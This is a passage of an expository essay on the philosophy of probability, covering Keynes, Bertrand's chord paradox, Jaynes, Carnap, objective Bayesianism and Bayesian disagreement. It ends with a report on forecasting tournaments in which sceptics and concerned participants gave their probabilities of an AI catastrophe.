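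Ramsey noticed in *Mr Keynes on Probability* that this device brings the contradiction back. If we cut the range of lengths into two numbered intervals, the lower one has probability 1/2, but if we cut the range of volumes into eight, the lowest has probability 1/8 and contains the same cubes. Ramsey's own example was the density of a substance and its specific volume (the volume of a fixed mass). He seems to have overlooked Keynes's remark that the device does not work there, because no definite units tell us which ranges are equal. Keynes thought density and specific volume were two conventional ways of putting numbers on one quality. But this reply does not help with the cubes, since centimetres and cubic centimetres are both definite units. Keynes must either refuse to give the cubes a probability or allow both 1/2 and 1/8.

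Ramsey preferred to restrict the principle to a finite number of fully specific alternatives, as with dice, coins and cards. He concluded that in cases like the cubes, no logical relation holds between evidence and conclusion.

Even a finite number of alternatives can be counted in different ways. Suppose two cards from different packs lie face down, and we turn one over and find that it is black. If the four arrangements of colours were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the other card is black is 1/2. If instead "both black", "both red" and "one of each" were equally likely, the probability is 2/3. Keynes chose the four arrangements, because "one of each" can come about in two ways and "both black" in only one. This is sensible for cards from two packs. But if we count coin tosses in the same way, we get the same result as Wittgenstein's truth tables, and nobody can learn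 anything from the first ten tosses. Ruth's 0.75 comes from treating every proportion of heads as equally likely, which is the kind of count Keynes rejected.

### A chord drawn at random

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known problem of this kind in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than one of the triangle's sides? There are three tempting answers:

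- The chord is longer if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If every distance from the centre is equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
- Turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer if its other end is on the arc opposite that corner. If every point on the circle is equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
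- The midpoints of the longer chords fill an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the large circle, the probability is 1/4.

Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that there are only two ways to resolve the paradox: show that Bertrand treated several different problems as one, or show that he posed a single problem with a single answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the second approach in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). He started from the requirement that people in the same state of knowledge must assign the same probabilities, which restates the weak sense of "subjective".

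Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand did not say how large the circle was, where it was, or which way the observer was facing. If the problem has a definite answer, Jaynes argued, the answer cannot depend on any of these. For a circle of radius *R*, he showed that if the size makes no difference, the probability that the chord's midpoint is within a distance *r* of the centre must be

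(r/R)^q, for some positive number q.

The chord is longer than the side of the triangle when *r* is less than *R*/2, so the probability Bertrand asked for is (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 when *q* = 1 and 1/4 when *q* = 2. The answer 1/3 is ruled out because straws distributed over one circle in the way it assumes could not be distributed in the same way over a smaller circle inside it. If the distribution must also stay the same when the circle moves slightly to one side, only *q* = 1 is possible, so Jaynes's answer was 1/2.

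Jaynes and a colleague tested this by standing up and tossing broom straws at a circle five inches across. The lengths of the chords made by the 128 straws that hit it closely matched his prediction. He explained that any other pattern would have to vary from one circle to the next, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such variation.

The experiment supports Jaynes's answer for thrown straws, but it doesn't show that someone who knows only that a chord was drawn "at random" should answer 1/2. We also draw a chord at random if we spin a pointer twice to choose two points on the rim and then join them, and about a third of those chords will be longer than the triangle's side. Jaynes admitted that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords, and he claimed only that if the problem has an answer, he had found it.

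Later work casts doubt on this assumption. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that Jaynes's method can produce every answer that the principle of indifference can, because we can express the same symmetries mathematically in different ways, depending on how we select the chord. It also describes a simple experiment that supports a different answer from Jaynes's. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) applies a formal version of the principle that requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with it.

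Bertrand blamed the paradox on infinity, and Ramsey's restriction to finite alternatives was meant to avoid such trouble. But *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) recreates the paradox with finite sets of equally likely chords. To see how this could happen, suppose we mark a thousand evenly spaced points on the circle and list every chord that joins two of them. About a third of these chords are longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. If we instead list chords in a thousand directions, at a thousand evenly spaced distances from the centre, about half are longer. Both lists are finite, and the principle of indifference does not determine which to use.

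### Rules that do not depend on the units

Jaynes's approach works better for the cubes, at least at first. If our probabilities should not depend on whether we measure in centimetres or inches, then ranges with the same ratio between their ends must be equally probable, so a side between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.5 and 1. If we also know that every side is at least 0.1 centimetres, the probability that a side is at most 0.5 is log 5 / log 10, or 0.70. The volumes then run from 0.001 to 1, and the probability that a volume is at most 0.125 is log 125 / log 1,000. This is also 0.70, so the calculations for sides and volumes no longer contradict each other.

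But the method needs a smallest size for the cubes, and the original problem did not give one. If we lower the limit to 0.01 centimetres, the probability rises to 0.85, and it approaches 1 as the limit approaches zero.

Van Fraassen reports a worse difficulty, which Peter Milne found in an old example about wine and water. A glass holds ten cubic centimetres of the two liquids, with at least one cubic centimetre of each. The probability that at least half of the mixture is water is 0.27 if we apply the same rule to the proportion of water in the glass, but 0.50 if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes conceded that the principle of indifference remains ambiguous here.

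The statistician Harold Jeffreys looked for priors that would give the same results however we describe the unknown quantity. His best-known rule weights each possible value by how sharply an experiment can distinguish it from nearby values. For a coin tossed a fixed number of times, the rule amounts to starting with half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail. After eight heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 8.5/11, or about 0.77.

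This would be a third answer for Ruth and Omar to consider, but it depends on when the stranger planned to stop tossing. Suppose the tenth toss was the second tail, and the stranger had planned to stop at the second tail instead of after ten tosses. Jeffreys's rule now starts with half an imaginary head and no imaginary tails, and gives 8.5/10.5, or 0.81. It is hard to see why the stranger's plan should give anyone information about the coin, although one could count the plan as part of the evidence, so that people who know different plans may have different probabilities.

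A recent exchange about Bertrand's chord helps explain why these rules keep running into trouble. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, defends a proposal he and a colleague made in 2014. Under this proposal, we first decide what we are tossing, then average over all the ways of tossing it. A stick gives a probability of 1/2, two pebbles marking the ends of the chord give 1/3, and one pebble marking its midpoint gives 1/4. Shackel had objected that we cannot take this average without deciding how probable each way of tossing is, so the same paradox arises again for the ways of tossing.

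Sassoli de Bianchi answers this well by proving that we do not need to choose one set of probabilities for the ways of tossing, because every choice that treats intervals of equal length alike leads to the same average. But he also proves that no choice stays the same both when we rearrange the intervals and when we stretch some and shrink others. We therefore need something else to determine which intervals count as equal, and he thinks it has to be a physical description of what we toss. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". In the cube example, the probability is 1/2 if we treat equal lengths alike and 1/8 if we treat equal volumes alike, and choosing between length and volume was the original problem.

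### A die whose average is known

In 1957 Jaynes had proposed another rule, the principle of maximum entropy, for people who have some evidence but not enough to settle every probability. Entropy, in the sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the word, measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable. Jaynes's rule is to choose the set of probabilities with the greatest entropy among those that fit the evidence.

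Suppose we know only that a die's average throw is 3.5. The rule gives each face 1/6. If we know instead that the average is 4.5, it gives these probabilities:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it. Many other sets of probabilities also give an average of 4.5. For example, the die might land only on four and five, each half the time, but nothing in the evidence supports ruling out the other four faces. The entropy of that alternative is 0.69, compared with 1.61 for the probabilities in the table and 1.79 for a fair die (using natural logarithms).

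This is the most attractive rule so far, and Cheeseman later recommended it for artificial intelligence. But when we have no evidence beyond a list of possibilities, it makes them all equally probable, as the principle of indifference does, so its results depend on how we draw up the list. The die example works so well because everybody would list the six faces in the same way.

### Carnap's search for a logic of probability

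Carnap hoped to avoid arbitrary lists by working in a formal language, in which anyone can check what the possibilities are. Take a language with names for three tosses and the predicates "heads" and "tails". A state description gives the result of every toss, such as heads, heads, tails, so there are eight of them. Carnap gave each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis is then

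weight of the descriptions where both are true / weight of those where the evidence is true.

Giving every sequence the same weight would again prevent anyone from learning from experience. Carnap at one time favoured a measure called m*, which produces Ruth's probabilities. It gives the same weight to each possible number of heads, then divides that weight equally among the sequences with that number. Three heads can happen in only one way, so that sequence gets 1/4. Two heads and a tail can happen in three ways, so each of those sequences gets 1/12. After two heads, the probability of a third is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/4 + 1/12, or 3/4.

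A formal language does not remove the arbitrariness, however. Suppose we add predicates for whether the coin lands on the left or right half of the table. There are now four kinds of toss, two of them heads. After eight heads in ten tosses, m* gives heads on the next toss a probability of (8 + 2)/(10 + 4), or 0.71, instead of Ruth's 0.75, although nobody thinks the side of the table matters. *Logical (Conditional) Probability* proves that no measure meeting Carnap's other basic requirements can both treat all the kinds of toss alike and remain unaffected when we add predicates.

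Carnap then looked for every rule that satisfies a set of axioms. The names of the tosses must not matter, for instance, and the probability of an outcome must depend only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of trials. For a single set of *k* outcomes, this leads to the formula that described Ruth and Omar:

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where *n* is the number of trials and *n_i* is the number with the outcome in question. It is a compromise between the observed frequency, *n_i*/*n*, and an equal share, 1/*k*, and λ says how much the equal share counts. Suppose a die lands on six in four of its first ten throws. With λ = 6, the probability of another six is 5/16, or 0.31. With λ = 60, it is 14/70, or 0.20. If λ is close to zero the probability is nearly 0.40, and if λ is enormous it is barely above 1/6.

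The axioms allow any positive λ. Carnap considered several arguments for choosing a value, but they did not all lead to the same one. One was that λ reflects how evenly we expect the outcomes to be balanced before we see any of them. *Logical (Conditional) Probability* calls this too vague for a theory meant to hold independently of experience. It is also very close to Savage's view. If λ depends on what a person expects, then two people with the same evidence but different expectations can have different probabilities without breaking any rule of logic. Carnap came to base even his axioms on "our intuitive judgments concerning inductive validity", and he seems to have abandoned the goal of finding one correct function.

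Even so, Carnap did not become a personalist in Savage's sense, since his axioms exclude some coherent opinions, such as those of the watcher who was certain that exactly ten of the first twenty tosses would be heads. Carnap required people to give every state description a positive probability, and she gave most of them zero. He had no objection to the watcher who started with 20,000 imaginary tosses, since that is only a large λ, and his axioms require people to learn from experience without setting how fast.

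### Objective Bayesianism

Jon Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, defended a version of objective Bayesianism that keeps Carnap's original ambition but relies on maximum entropy. Objective Bayesians hold that coherence is not enough, and that a person's background knowledge should determine their probabilities. On Williamson's version, the probabilities must fit what the person knows about the world and otherwise be as non-committal as possible. If we know only that three ships left port and one sank, each has a probability of 1/3 of being the one that sank. But if we also remember that one was rotten and had an inexperienced captain, that ship is the most likely to have sunk.

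Different pieces of knowledge may suggest different probabilities. In Williamson's example, a penny's symmetry suggests 0.50 for heads, 47 heads in a hundred tosses suggest 0.47, and a report from the mint suggests 0.45. He allowed any value from 0.45 to 0.50, then used maximum entropy to select 0.50. If the list of possibilities is finite, exactly one of the permitted sets of probabilities has the greatest entropy, so everyone with the same knowledge will agree.

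The result is less appealing for Ruth and Omar. If the coin's symmetry suggests 0.50 and their ten tosses suggest 0.80, the permitted values run from 0.50 to 0.80, and 0.50 has the greatest entropy. Ruth and Omar would agree, but only by ignoring the tosses. Williamson discussed a related objection, that on his rule observing a million black ravens would leave the probability that the next raven is black at 1/2. He replied that we also know the birds are all ravens, which connects them, but he admitted that turning such knowledge into numbers would take much more work.

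He also accepted that the probabilities depend on language. Someone whose only relevant word is "colourful" gives a probability of 1/2 to a book not being colourful. Someone who has the words "red", "blue" and "green", and treats each as equally likely to apply or not, gives a probability of 1/8 to none of them applying. If a colourful book is one that is red, blue or green, these are the same possibility. Williamson's answer was that a language contains knowledge about the world, as when people who live among snow have many words for it, so two people with different languages have different background knowledge. This is plausible for snow, but much less so for the cubes, since everyone has words for both length and volume.

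It is also unclear why people should be non-committal. Williamson admitted that the evidence does not favour one permitted set of probabilities over another. He thought the best argument for being non-committal was caution. If a patient has either meningitis or flu and nothing indicates which, it would be reckless to give meningitis a probability of zero. Caution is a good reason to avoid zero, but it doesn't explain why 0.5 is better than 0.4 or 0.7. And if caution is the reason for choosing 0.5, that number no longer measures how strongly the evidence supports meningitis, which is what Keynes wanted a probability to measure.

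### Whether two people can have the same information

Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, argue that identical background information cannot always fix identical probabilities. One of their reasons is that much of what people know is too vague to put into numbers. They take an example from Keynes, who said that a stranger might use the Post Office's statistics to judge how likely Keynes was to post a letter without a stamp, but that the statistics were of little use to Keynes himself, because he knew his own habits. Williamson had suggested that someone who knows only that he is more absent-minded than average should give this mistake a probability between the Post Office average and 1. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan object that Williamson did not show how to get from this range to a single number.

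The number that maximum entropy gives is not sensible. Suppose one letter in a thousand has no stamp, and a man is slightly more absent-minded than average. The probability that he forgot the stamp is then between 0.001 and 1, and the value in that range with the greatest entropy is 0.5, so he would have to think it as likely as not that he had forgotten it. He knows more than this about himself, but the rule cannot use that knowledge until somebody puts it into numbers.

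Their other main example is fitting a curve to data. The data might come from a straight line, a quadratic curve, a cubic curve, and so on without end. Two scientists agree that simpler curves deserve higher priors. One gives the first three 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, halving the probability each time. The other gives them 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09, dividing by about 2.7 each time. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan say the scientists could have the same background information and still differ, perhaps because of their "mental make-up".

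An objective Bayesian can reply that this only shows that people might disagree, not that both would be reasonable. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan expect a similar reply, that the theory describes a goal rather than what people actually do. But maximum entropy cannot be used to identify which scientist is mistaken, because it would normally start from equal probabilities, and infinitely many curves cannot have equal probabilities that add up to 1. Williamson had conceded that some choices are subjective when there are infinitely many possibilities. He thought this hardly mattered, because the world is probably finite and infinity is only a tool for reasoning about it. But scientists do use such lists of curves, and their results can depend on the priors they choose.

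Bandyopadhyay and Brittan also ask what it means for two scientists to have the same information. If that information includes the rule of halving the probability at each step, the scientists will agree, but only because we have counted the prior as part of their information. If it includes only a preference for simplicity, they can disagree. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan therefore settle for a compromise in which simplicity usually ranks the hypotheses without giving each an exact probability. This is close to Keynes's view that we can often rank probabilities that we cannot measure.

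Ruth and Omar must agree about the die if both accept that its six faces are the right alternatives and that they should be non-committal. They must also agree about the straws if both accept Jaynes's symmetries, and about the coin if both accept the same λ. But the ten tosses do not determine λ, just as the factory's cubes do not determine whether to think in lengths or volumes. An objectivist could treat λ as Williamson treated language, as part of what a person knows. Ruth and Omar would then never have had the same evidence. This would preserve the claim that the same evidence fixes the same probability, but only because any disagreement about the prior would count as a difference in evidence.

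## Whether shared evidence and discussion end disagreement

A personalist can admit that ten tosses do not determine λ but reply that the choice of λ hardly matters in the long run, since 800 heads in 1,000 tosses would bring Ruth's probability to 0.799 and Omar's to 0.794. In 1963 Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman wrote that such merging of opinions is one reason why people call empirical research "objective". If so, science may not need Keynes's logical relation, because people with different priors will reach nearly the same probabilities without it. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart quote the 1963 remark and argue against the hope behind it, that rational people who learn the same evidence will resolve their disagreements.

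Even with the coin, opinions can merge slowly. If four fifths of *n* tosses are heads, Ruth's probability is 0.6/(n + 2) below 0.80 and Omar's is 6/(n + 20) below it. Both gaps shrink towards zero as *n* grows, but Ruth and Omar need about 5,400 tosses to come within 0.001 of each other. The stubborn watcher with 20,000 imaginary tosses needs 580,000 real ones to come within 0.01 of 0.80.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

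Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* that, under some conditions, a person is almost certain that enough observations will make her almost certain of the truth. She must have a finite list of hypotheses, exactly one of them true, and give each a positive probability. Under each hypothesis, the observations must be independent and have the same chances of each outcome, and no two hypotheses may imply exactly the same chances. If two people meet these conditions and agree on how probable each hypothesis makes each observation, both can expect to end up convinced of the same hypothesis.

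Suppose Ruth and Omar are sure that the coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80 percent of the time. Ruth's probability that it is biased is 0.50, and Omar's is 0.01. Eight heads in ten tosses are 6.9 times as probable if the coin is biased as if it is fair, so Ruth's probability rises to 0.87 and Omar's to 0.06. Their probabilities are now further apart than at the start, although both have risen. After 40 heads in 50 tosses, Ruth's is above 0.999 and Omar's is 0.99.

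In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that requires neither the finite list nor the independent observations. As Nielsen and Stewart present it, Ruth and Omar receive the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they have opinions about. Ruth must give probability zero to every proposition to which Omar gives zero, a condition that mathematicians call absolute continuity. She then gives probability 1 to the largest gap between her probabilities and Omar's, across all propositions, shrinking to zero.

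With their original priors, Ruth and Omar satisfy these conditions in both directions, because each gives some probability to every range of biases. They can therefore expect to agree eventually about the whole future series of tosses, not just the next one. But neither theorem limits how long this takes. For any number of tosses, someone could have a coherent prior that would keep them in disagreement for longer.

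### When one person rules out what another allows

The watcher who is certain that exactly ten of the first twenty tosses will be heads does not satisfy the conditions. Ruth's prior gives that result a probability of only 1/21. If the coin keeps landing heads four times in five, the eleventh head will come at about the fourteenth toss. The watcher gave an eleventh head zero probability, so Bayes's rule would require her to divide by zero, and she cannot learn from that toss.

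People can also fail to merge when neither has ruled out any finite series of tosses. Suppose Omar now gives a probability of 0.9 that the coin is perfectly fair, and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over all the possible biases. Ruth still spreads all her belief evenly, so she gives zero probability to any exact value, including one half. If the coin is perfectly fair, Omar will become more and more certain that it is, while Ruth's probability will stay at zero.

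Nielsen and Stewart prove a general result about such cases. It splits Omar's prior into a part that gives zero to everything Ruth gives zero, here with a weight of 0.1, and a part concentrated on something to which she gives zero, here with a weight of 0.9. Omar must then give a probability of 0.1 to eventual consensus with Ruth and 0.9 to eventual polarization, in which the largest gap between their probabilities approaches 1. This leaves zero probability that they settle at some gap in between. Although both are coherent, Ruth must give probability 1 to consensus, because Omar gives a positive probability to everything that she does.

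The disagreement in this example would not affect their bets on the next toss, since their probabilities would both approach one half. It would matter more to scientists who want to know whether an exact hypothesis is true, such as the hypothesis that a drug has no effect at all.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that no principle of rationality requires absolute continuity. When there are infinitely many possibilities, as with the exact bias of a coin, everyone may have to assign probability zero to some propositions, and coherence does not determine which. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that a scientific community is defined partly by its members ruling out the same things. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make the initial agreement the theorem needs true of scientists by definition, but would not explain why people outside the community should share it.

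### Evidence that drives people apart

Real people never have infinite evidence, and a finite amount can increase their disagreement. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts consider an election with two candidates from each of two parties. They then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries.

| Candidate | Expert A, before | Expert A, after | Expert B, before | Expert B, after |
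|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Party X) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 (Party X) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 3 (Party Y) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 (Party Y) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Party X wins | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Expert A thinks Party X has chosen its weaker candidate to face Party Y's stronger one. Expert B thinks Party X has chosen the strongest candidate of the four. Both have updated correctly, and neither started with an extreme opinion.

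They move apart because they disagree about what the news indicates. Expert A would have given these primary results a probability of 0.40 if Party X was going to win the election and 0.57 if it was not. Expert B's figures are 0.86 and 0.60. In general, evidence pushes two people further apart when the more doubtful one takes it as a sign that the answer is no and the more confident one takes it as a sign that the answer is yes. Savage's theorem excludes such cases by requiring people to agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence.

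Psychologists once treated this kind of polarization as proof of bias. In a 1979 experiment, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies, and each side became more confident. Lee Ross, one of the psychologists behind the experiment, and Craig Anderson wrote in 1982 that no reasonable way of using evidence could produce this. Nielsen and Stewart's example refutes this claim, but it does not show that the people in the experiment reasoned like the polling experts.

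Shared evidence can even make people disagree about a claim on which they had agreed. Suppose Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.1, Omar gives it 0.9, and both think that a fair coin has nothing to do with the weather. Both then give 0.5 to the claim that either it will rain and the coin will land heads, or it will not rain and the coin will land tails. If they see the coin land heads, Ruth's probability for that claim falls to 0.1 and Omar's rises to 0.9. This is the social counterpart of dilation. Their new disagreement comes from the one they already had about rain, and the largest gap between their probabilities on any proposition is 0.8 both before and after the toss. But Nielsen and Stewart also give a version of the election in which the largest gap grows, from 0.29 to 0.33.

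Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, finds that evidence of a connection between issues can polarize people who have opinions on them. For example, suppose Ruth gives each of two unrelated claims a probability of 0.6 and Omar gives each 0.4. They then learn that the claims are either both true or both false. Ruth's probability for each claim rises to 0.69 and Omar's falls to 0.31, so they are further apart on both issues. Danenberg also proves that Bayesians cannot polarize in some stronger senses, which require more than diverging probabilities on the separate issues. In this example, Ruth considers "both true" 2.25 times as probable as "both false" before and after she learns of the connection.

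People may also disagree about how far to trust the source of their evidence. Suppose Ruth and Omar no longer watch the coin but hear the results from the stranger, who keeps reporting heads 80 percent of the time. Ruth thinks the stranger is honest and concludes that the coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. Omar thinks the stranger reports 60 percent of tails as heads. A fair coin would then also be reported as heads 80 percent of the time, so more reports will never settle their disagreement. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen 2025) uses a model with possibly biased public information to explain why disagreement can persist however much information people receive.

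Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, suggest that something similar happened in September 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified before the United States Senate. In a poll before the hearing, 32 percent of people believed Ford, 26 percent believed Kavanaugh, and 42 percent were unsure. Days after the hearing, the figures were 45, 33 and 22 percent, with 73 percent of Democrats believing Ford and 74 percent of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. Coherent updating could have produced this partisan split if people interpreted the testimony in light of different background beliefs. The polls cannot show that it did, because partisans who ignored the testimony and sided with their party would have produced the same figures.

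One test separates Bayesian polarization from other kinds. A Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after the next piece of evidence. Omar, at 0.60, will go to 0.613 if the next toss is heads and 0.581 if it is tails, and by his own probabilities these average 0.60. If he expected his probability to rise on average, it should already be higher. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, objects that real opinions often drift predictably because people sort themselves into like-minded groups. Someone who moves to a town where nearly everyone votes for one party may foresee that she will come to agree with them. Dorst concludes only that standard Bayesian models cannot explain her change of opinion, not that she is irrational. So the proof that Bayesians can polarize does not show that all actual polarization is rational.

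### When people know different things

Most people who disagree have different evidence, and each can treat the other's opinion as a clue to what the other knows. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge requires each person to know the other's posterior, to know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end (Pacuit and Yang, 2025, *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*).

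Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and will pay a prize if it is the 1 or the 4. Ruth and Omar both begin by giving each card a probability of 1/4. Ruth then learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), while Omar learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows which question the other has had answered. The card is the 1.

Ruth knows that the card is the 1 or the 2, so her probability for a prize is 1/2. Omar knows that it is the 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can also work out the other's figure. Ruth knows that the card is not the 4, so she can tell that Omar's probability is 1/3. Omar knows that Ruth's probability would be 1/2 whether the card was low or high. Yet Omar's figure is not common knowledge, because he cannot rule out the 3. If the card were the 3, Ruth would think it might be the 4, in which case Omar would be certain of a prize.

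Once they start talking, they soon agree. Omar announces 1/3, so Ruth knows that he has not seen the 4. If the card were the 3, Ruth could now identify it, and her probability for a prize would fall to zero. Instead she repeats 1/2. Omar concludes that the card is low and moves to 1/2 too.

The proof averages posteriors over a set of cards. The set is the smallest one that contains the true card and, for every card in it, all the cards that Ruth or Omar cannot tell apart from that card. Anything that is common knowledge holds for every card in the set, so if Ruth's posterior *r* is common knowledge, she would have that posterior whichever card in the set was the true one. Her probability for a prize given the whole set is an average of her posteriors within it, so it is also *r*. By the same reasoning, Omar's probability given the whole set equals his posterior. They have the same prior,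 so they give a prize the same probability given the set, and their posteriors are equal.

Before the conversation, the set contained all four cards. Ruth's posterior would have been 1/2 for any of them. Omar's would have been 1/3 for three cards and 1 for the fourth, which averages to 1/2, but his actual posterior was 1/3. After the conversation, the set contained only the 1 and the 2, and both posteriors were 1/2.

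People can agree on a probability without having shared everything they know. Suppose Ruth sees one fair coin land and Omar sees another. Each gives a probability of 1/2 that the coins match, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's figure. They could find out whether the coins match by telling each other what they saw.

The result also does not depend on perfect common knowledge. Pacuit and Yang report a version in which people need only believe, to a degree of at least *p*, what the original result requires them to know. Their posteriors can then differ by at most 1 − *p*, or five percentage points if *p* is 0.95. Economists have used Aumann's result to argue that people with a common prior should not bet against each other merely because they have different information. For example, if Omar is eager to sell Ruth a ticket, she should consider what he might know that she doesn't.

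None of this affects their disagreement over the original coin. Because they started with different priors, neither has to change their probability, even if they discuss the coin until their probabilities of 0.75 and 0.60 are common knowledge.

### Whether people share a prior

Economists already knew the common prior when Aumann published his theorem. John Harsanyi had used it in 1967 and 1968 to analyse games whose players do not know one another's circumstances, attributing differences in the players' probabilities to differences in their information. Aumann later defended this practice by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. His argument takes probability to be "subjective" in the weak sense, which Savage had seen no reason to accept.

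Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that rationality does not require a common prior. Economists generally took their account of probability from Savage, whose postulates do not require different people to have the same prior. Morris also rejected the worry that allowing different priors would let economists explain anything.

Faruk Gul raised a different objection in 1998. The word "prior" suggests a time before anyone had private information, but in most situations there was no such time. People have only their present beliefs, so it is unclear what it means to say they once shared a prior. Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, and that the assumption still has a definite meaning, which is that people's probabilities differ only because their information does. This is a reasonable answer to Gul, but it does not answer Morris, because showing that the assumption is meaningful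 does not show that it is true.

We can also ask whether people's present beliefs *could* have come from a single prior, whatever their history. Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, show that checking people two at a time is not always enough to find out. Two people pass the check if, whenever both give a positive probability to the possibilities they have in common, they would agree after restricting themselves to those. Ruth and Omar fail it, since they have the same evidence about the coin and still disagree. But three people may pass in every pairing and still have no common prior. Suppose they are trying to identify a metal:

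| What the person has noticed | Remaining possibilities |
|---|---|
| It is grey | platinum 0.2, aluminium 0.5, iron 0.3 |
| It tarnishes | iron 0.2, bismuth 0.3, copper 0.5 |
| It is precious | bismuth 0.2, platinum 0.3, gold 0.5 |

Any two of them have exactly one metal in common, so if they pooled their evidence, both would be certain of that metal. But no common prior can fit all three rows, because it would have to make iron more probable than platinum to fit the first, bismuth more probable than iron to fit the second, and platinum more probable than bismuth to fit the third.

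Biesel and colleagues find exactly when a group that passes every check in pairs must have a common prior. They represent each person as a point, join two points when the people have possibilities in common, and fill in a triangle when three people do. Passing the checks is enough if the resulting shape has no hole of a certain kind. In the example, the three points form an empty triangle because no metal is on all three lists, so at least one person must have wrongly excluded the true metal. If everyone's evidence is correct and nobody gives the true metal zero probability, passing the checks is enough. The harder cases involve people who are mistaken about their evidence as well as people who interpret it differently.

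Even people with a common prior may disagree when their information does not simply rule possibilities out. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, consider statements such as "complete recovery is at least twice as likely as partial recovery". Someone who doesn't know how the source arrived at such a statement cannot apply Bayes's rule to it. They can instead adopt the probabilities that fit the statement and are closest to their prior, but there are several ways to measure closeness, and more than one agrees with Bayes's rule when information only rules possibilities out. Suppose Ruth and Omar both start by giving no recovery, partial recovery and complete recovery 1/3 each, and both accept the statement. If they use two different standard measures, one of them will give complete recovery a probability of 0.436 and the other 0.444, a small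 difference that comes entirely from their choice of measure.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how far discussion brings opinions together. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, estimated risks to humanity. The median specialist in AI gave a 3 percent probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The participants had four months for discussion and were given incentives to present their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

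Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people, mostly recommended by people concerned about AI, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Such a catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

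Over eight weeks, the participants debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read material on the risks of AI, and most of them attended sessions with experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These were their probabilities for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

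| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Nearly all the change was on the concerned side, where six people lowered their figures and nobody raised theirs. Even this change may have had little to do with the discussion with the sceptics, because three of the six were reacting to news. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the three said they had become less worried because the public and governments were starting to respond to the dangers of AI.

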